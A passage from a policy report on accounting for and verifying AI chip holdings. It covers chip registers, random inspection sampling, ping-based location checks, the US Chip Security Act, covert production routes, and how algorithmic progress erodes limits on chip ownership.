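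The small number of manufacturers makes it easier to monitor chips made in Taiwan. China also has few plants, but that would help only if China agreed to inspections.

### Chips sold before any register existed

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and no common register recorded where they went. Rapid growth will soon make those chips a small share of the total, but Scher and colleagues argue against registering only new chips because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If only 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were missing from the register, that would be 200,000 H100e, about as much as Colossus had in March 2025.

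They would begin with the largest sites, which are the easiest to find. Under their timetable, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 H100e or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 would take until the second year, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in their legal text. They rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities for finding clusters of at least 1,000 H100e, but only somewhat useful for finding smaller ones.

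New chips will also be hard to track. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to pay employees to watch a production run and travel with the sealed crates. This practice was expensive and open to abuse, and AI chips now ship in the millions. The dispute over Megaspeed's missing chips shows how quickly records can stop matching the hardware.

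### Random checks

Inspectors don't have to visit every chip to test whether a register is accurate. If they choose chips at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If 1% of registered chips are missing and inspectors check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the register barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For a register of 1.4 million chips, the numbers are:

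| Chips missing | Share of the register | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 14,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1,400 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 140 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 16 | 0.001% | about 239,000 |

Checking a sample of registered chips can reveal smaller losses than the chip balance can. In the invented country, the balance couldn't reliably reveal a loss of fewer than 71,000 H100e, even with audited records. If each registered chip were an H100, 300 checks would probably reveal a loss one-fifth that size. But to enforce a limit of 16 H100e this way, inspectors would have to examine about one chip in six.

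Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a clerical error or an unreported repair. If an honest country is missing 0.5% of its chips for such reasons, a sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip 78% of the time. Finding one missing chip is therefore a reason to ask where it went. Finding three would suggest that about 1% are missing, but the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. To distinguish reliably between 0.5% and 1%, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear results in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a larger sample, more intrusive inspections and, in extreme cases, a demand to switch off some clusters during the investigation.

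The chips to be checked also have to be drawn at random from all sites. Suppose a register lists 100 data centres of equal size, and one of them is empty. If inspectors save on travel by checking 60 chips at each of five random sites, they will check 300 chips but have only a 5% chance of finding the empty site. The operator must also have no time to prepare. An operator who knows the chosen serial numbers a week ahead could borrow the missing chips back or put false labels on others.

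The main limitation is that a sample drawn from a register can't include chips that were never in it. All 300 sampled chips could be where they should be while an unregistered data centre runs 200,000 more. Inspectors could reduce this risk by also picking chips they come across in data centres, repair shops and second-hand markets and looking them up in the register. That would catch unregistered chips in places inspectors can enter, but not at a site they don't know about.

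### Location verification

Remote checks could cover far more chips than inspectors can visit. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses several such checks for export controls. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's authors, Feldgoise says the team judged five kinds of method on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks passed. Satellite positioning, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software all failed on security, and some had other faults as well.

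In a ping-based check, trusted servers exchange signals with a chip and time the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all, which is a particular problem for finding stockpiles.

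CSET compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET is still cautious about location checks. It thinks they would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but that the debate has given too little attention to their shortcomings. It recommends letting companies test different methods before the government mandates any, and using physical inspections to follow up leads.

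IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* is more optimistic. It describes a software-only version as feasible and fairly cheap, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. Besides helping to catch smugglers, that combination would be useful for a chip account, because a chip's first reply would show roughly when it began running.

Existing chips would need new firmware, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to install it. They also doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined government. A chip's location also reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. CSET's analysis contradicts the article's claim that tracking isn't feasible at scale,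 but the point about use is still valid. A register of locations would therefore have to be matched with rental contracts.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of these checks for exported chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the version of the Chip Security Act that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require high-performance chips under two export-control categories to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

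Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the bill text that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and would let it choose the mechanism, with "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that this wording doesn't require audits to be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that another option is an attestation by the company. If Commerce chose that option, it would still need something to check the attestation against, because an attestation is another declaration.

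The bill is close to becoming law. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to it (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and the final text could appear within days. The exact requirements will remain uncertain until it does.

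The committee's text would leave a large gap in a chip account because it applies only to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It wouldn't cover Huawei's chips or those installed in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. It also seems to exempt chips already abroad unless someone moves or resells them. The law could improve estimates of smuggling considerably, but it wouldn't let another country check an American declaration.

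The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, would be responsible for enforcement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so the agency may struggle to follow up the leads that location checks produce.

### Secret production

Building a complete secret supply chain would be very difficult. A country would need lithography machines, a trained workforce, memory and packaging, and a supplier, an employee or a foreign intelligence agency could notice any of these. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that even altering an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and becomes known to many people in the company.

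But a cheat doesn't need a complete secret supply chain. Huawei, for example, ordered Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies. TSMC's count of the dies could have been accurate, because the deception was about who the customer was. Monitors who counted only the factory's output would have missed it. To catch it, they would also have had to follow the dies to the packaging site.

A country could also divert part of a known production line. Suppose SMIC's 7 nm line processes roughly 20,000 wafers a month and SMIC secretly uses 1,000 of them for AI chips. At the yields reported for early 2025, those wafers would supply 16,000 working dies a month, enough for about 72,000 finished Ascend 910Cs a year. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice the change among SMIC's phone chips, but monitors inside the plant probably would notice it.

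The same chips would require about 770,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could also check memory supplies. But this is only about 6% of the 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled, so a producer could run a secret production line for years without placing a suspicious memory order.

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the method most likely to work. Perfect monitoring at TSMC would therefore do little to reassure the United States if it couldn't also inspect SMIC and Huawei's own plants. China would have a similar worry about factories in the United States.

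### Who keeps the records

Chip records are more independent than many fuel statistics when one company sells the chips and another declares them. That separation disappears when a company designs chips for its own use. To check Amazon's Trainium chips, an inspector would need records from TSMC and the memory makers. For Huawei's Ascend chips, even the foundry's records would come from a Chinese company.

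A vendor may also have reasons not to search thoroughly for its own missing products. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account. If it is accurate, the association gave lawmakers a more pessimistic technical assessment than Nvidia did.

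The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would protect privacy but make an independent check harder, because the authorities would never see the complete account. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after resale. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

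Choosing an inspector is harder for an international agreement. Baker and colleagues think countries would trust a neutral body more readily, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China verify each other's compliance in parallel, coordinated by a shared technical body. That seems wise, since neither country is likely to accept the other's figures.

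Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026, Reuters reported in December. It is still unclear whether these auditors will see chip records, which an audit of safety procedures wouldn't necessarily need. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027.

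If the auditors did get access, they could compare Nvidia's sales with the chips that Google, Meta and SpaceX own. They would still lack data on Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which aren't among the six. At OpenAI and Anthropic they would mostly find rental contracts. The companies would also choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for financial accounts.

### Whether chip holdings matter enough

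Baker and colleagues compare computing hardware with the other things AI developers need. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, researchers can work on many things, and electricity has countless other uses. AI chips are specialised, and large numbers of them need large buildings. That makes them the easiest input to account for, but a count of them may not be able to test every rule about AI.

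Chip accounting can test a cap on chip ownership quite directly. Inspectors would need declarations of who owns which chips and some assurance that nobody has hidden clusters, but they would not need to know what the chips were doing. A limit on training would require them to monitor how the chips were used, because every large data centre would have enough chips to break it. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 10,000 H100e could perform in just over a day at 50% utilisation.

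Better algorithms will weaken even an ownership cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, and the training time stays the same, a model that takes 100,000 H100e to train today would need:

| Years from now | Chips needed (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 |
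| 5 | 410 |
| 8 | 15 |

In the invented country, the requirement would drop below the audited balance's detection threshold within about four months. After eight years it would be below the 16 H100e that the draft agreement lets people keep unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress.

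At that point consumer computers would start to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict the research that produces better algorithms, which would be far more controversial than counting chips and much harder to verify, since there are no shipping records for algorithms. Baker and colleagues think that training spread over thousands of consumer devices would undermine methods that focus on AI chips, though such a project would involve many people who might report it.

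They also accept that no agreement can keep a fixed level of AI capability out of reach forever. They think verification should focus on the most advanced systems, which still need the most chips, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap. Rules that slow chip production could extend that time, but at considerable cost. A chip account would suit this narrower purpose much better than it would suit enforcing a permanent ban, because it would only have to find the largest projects.
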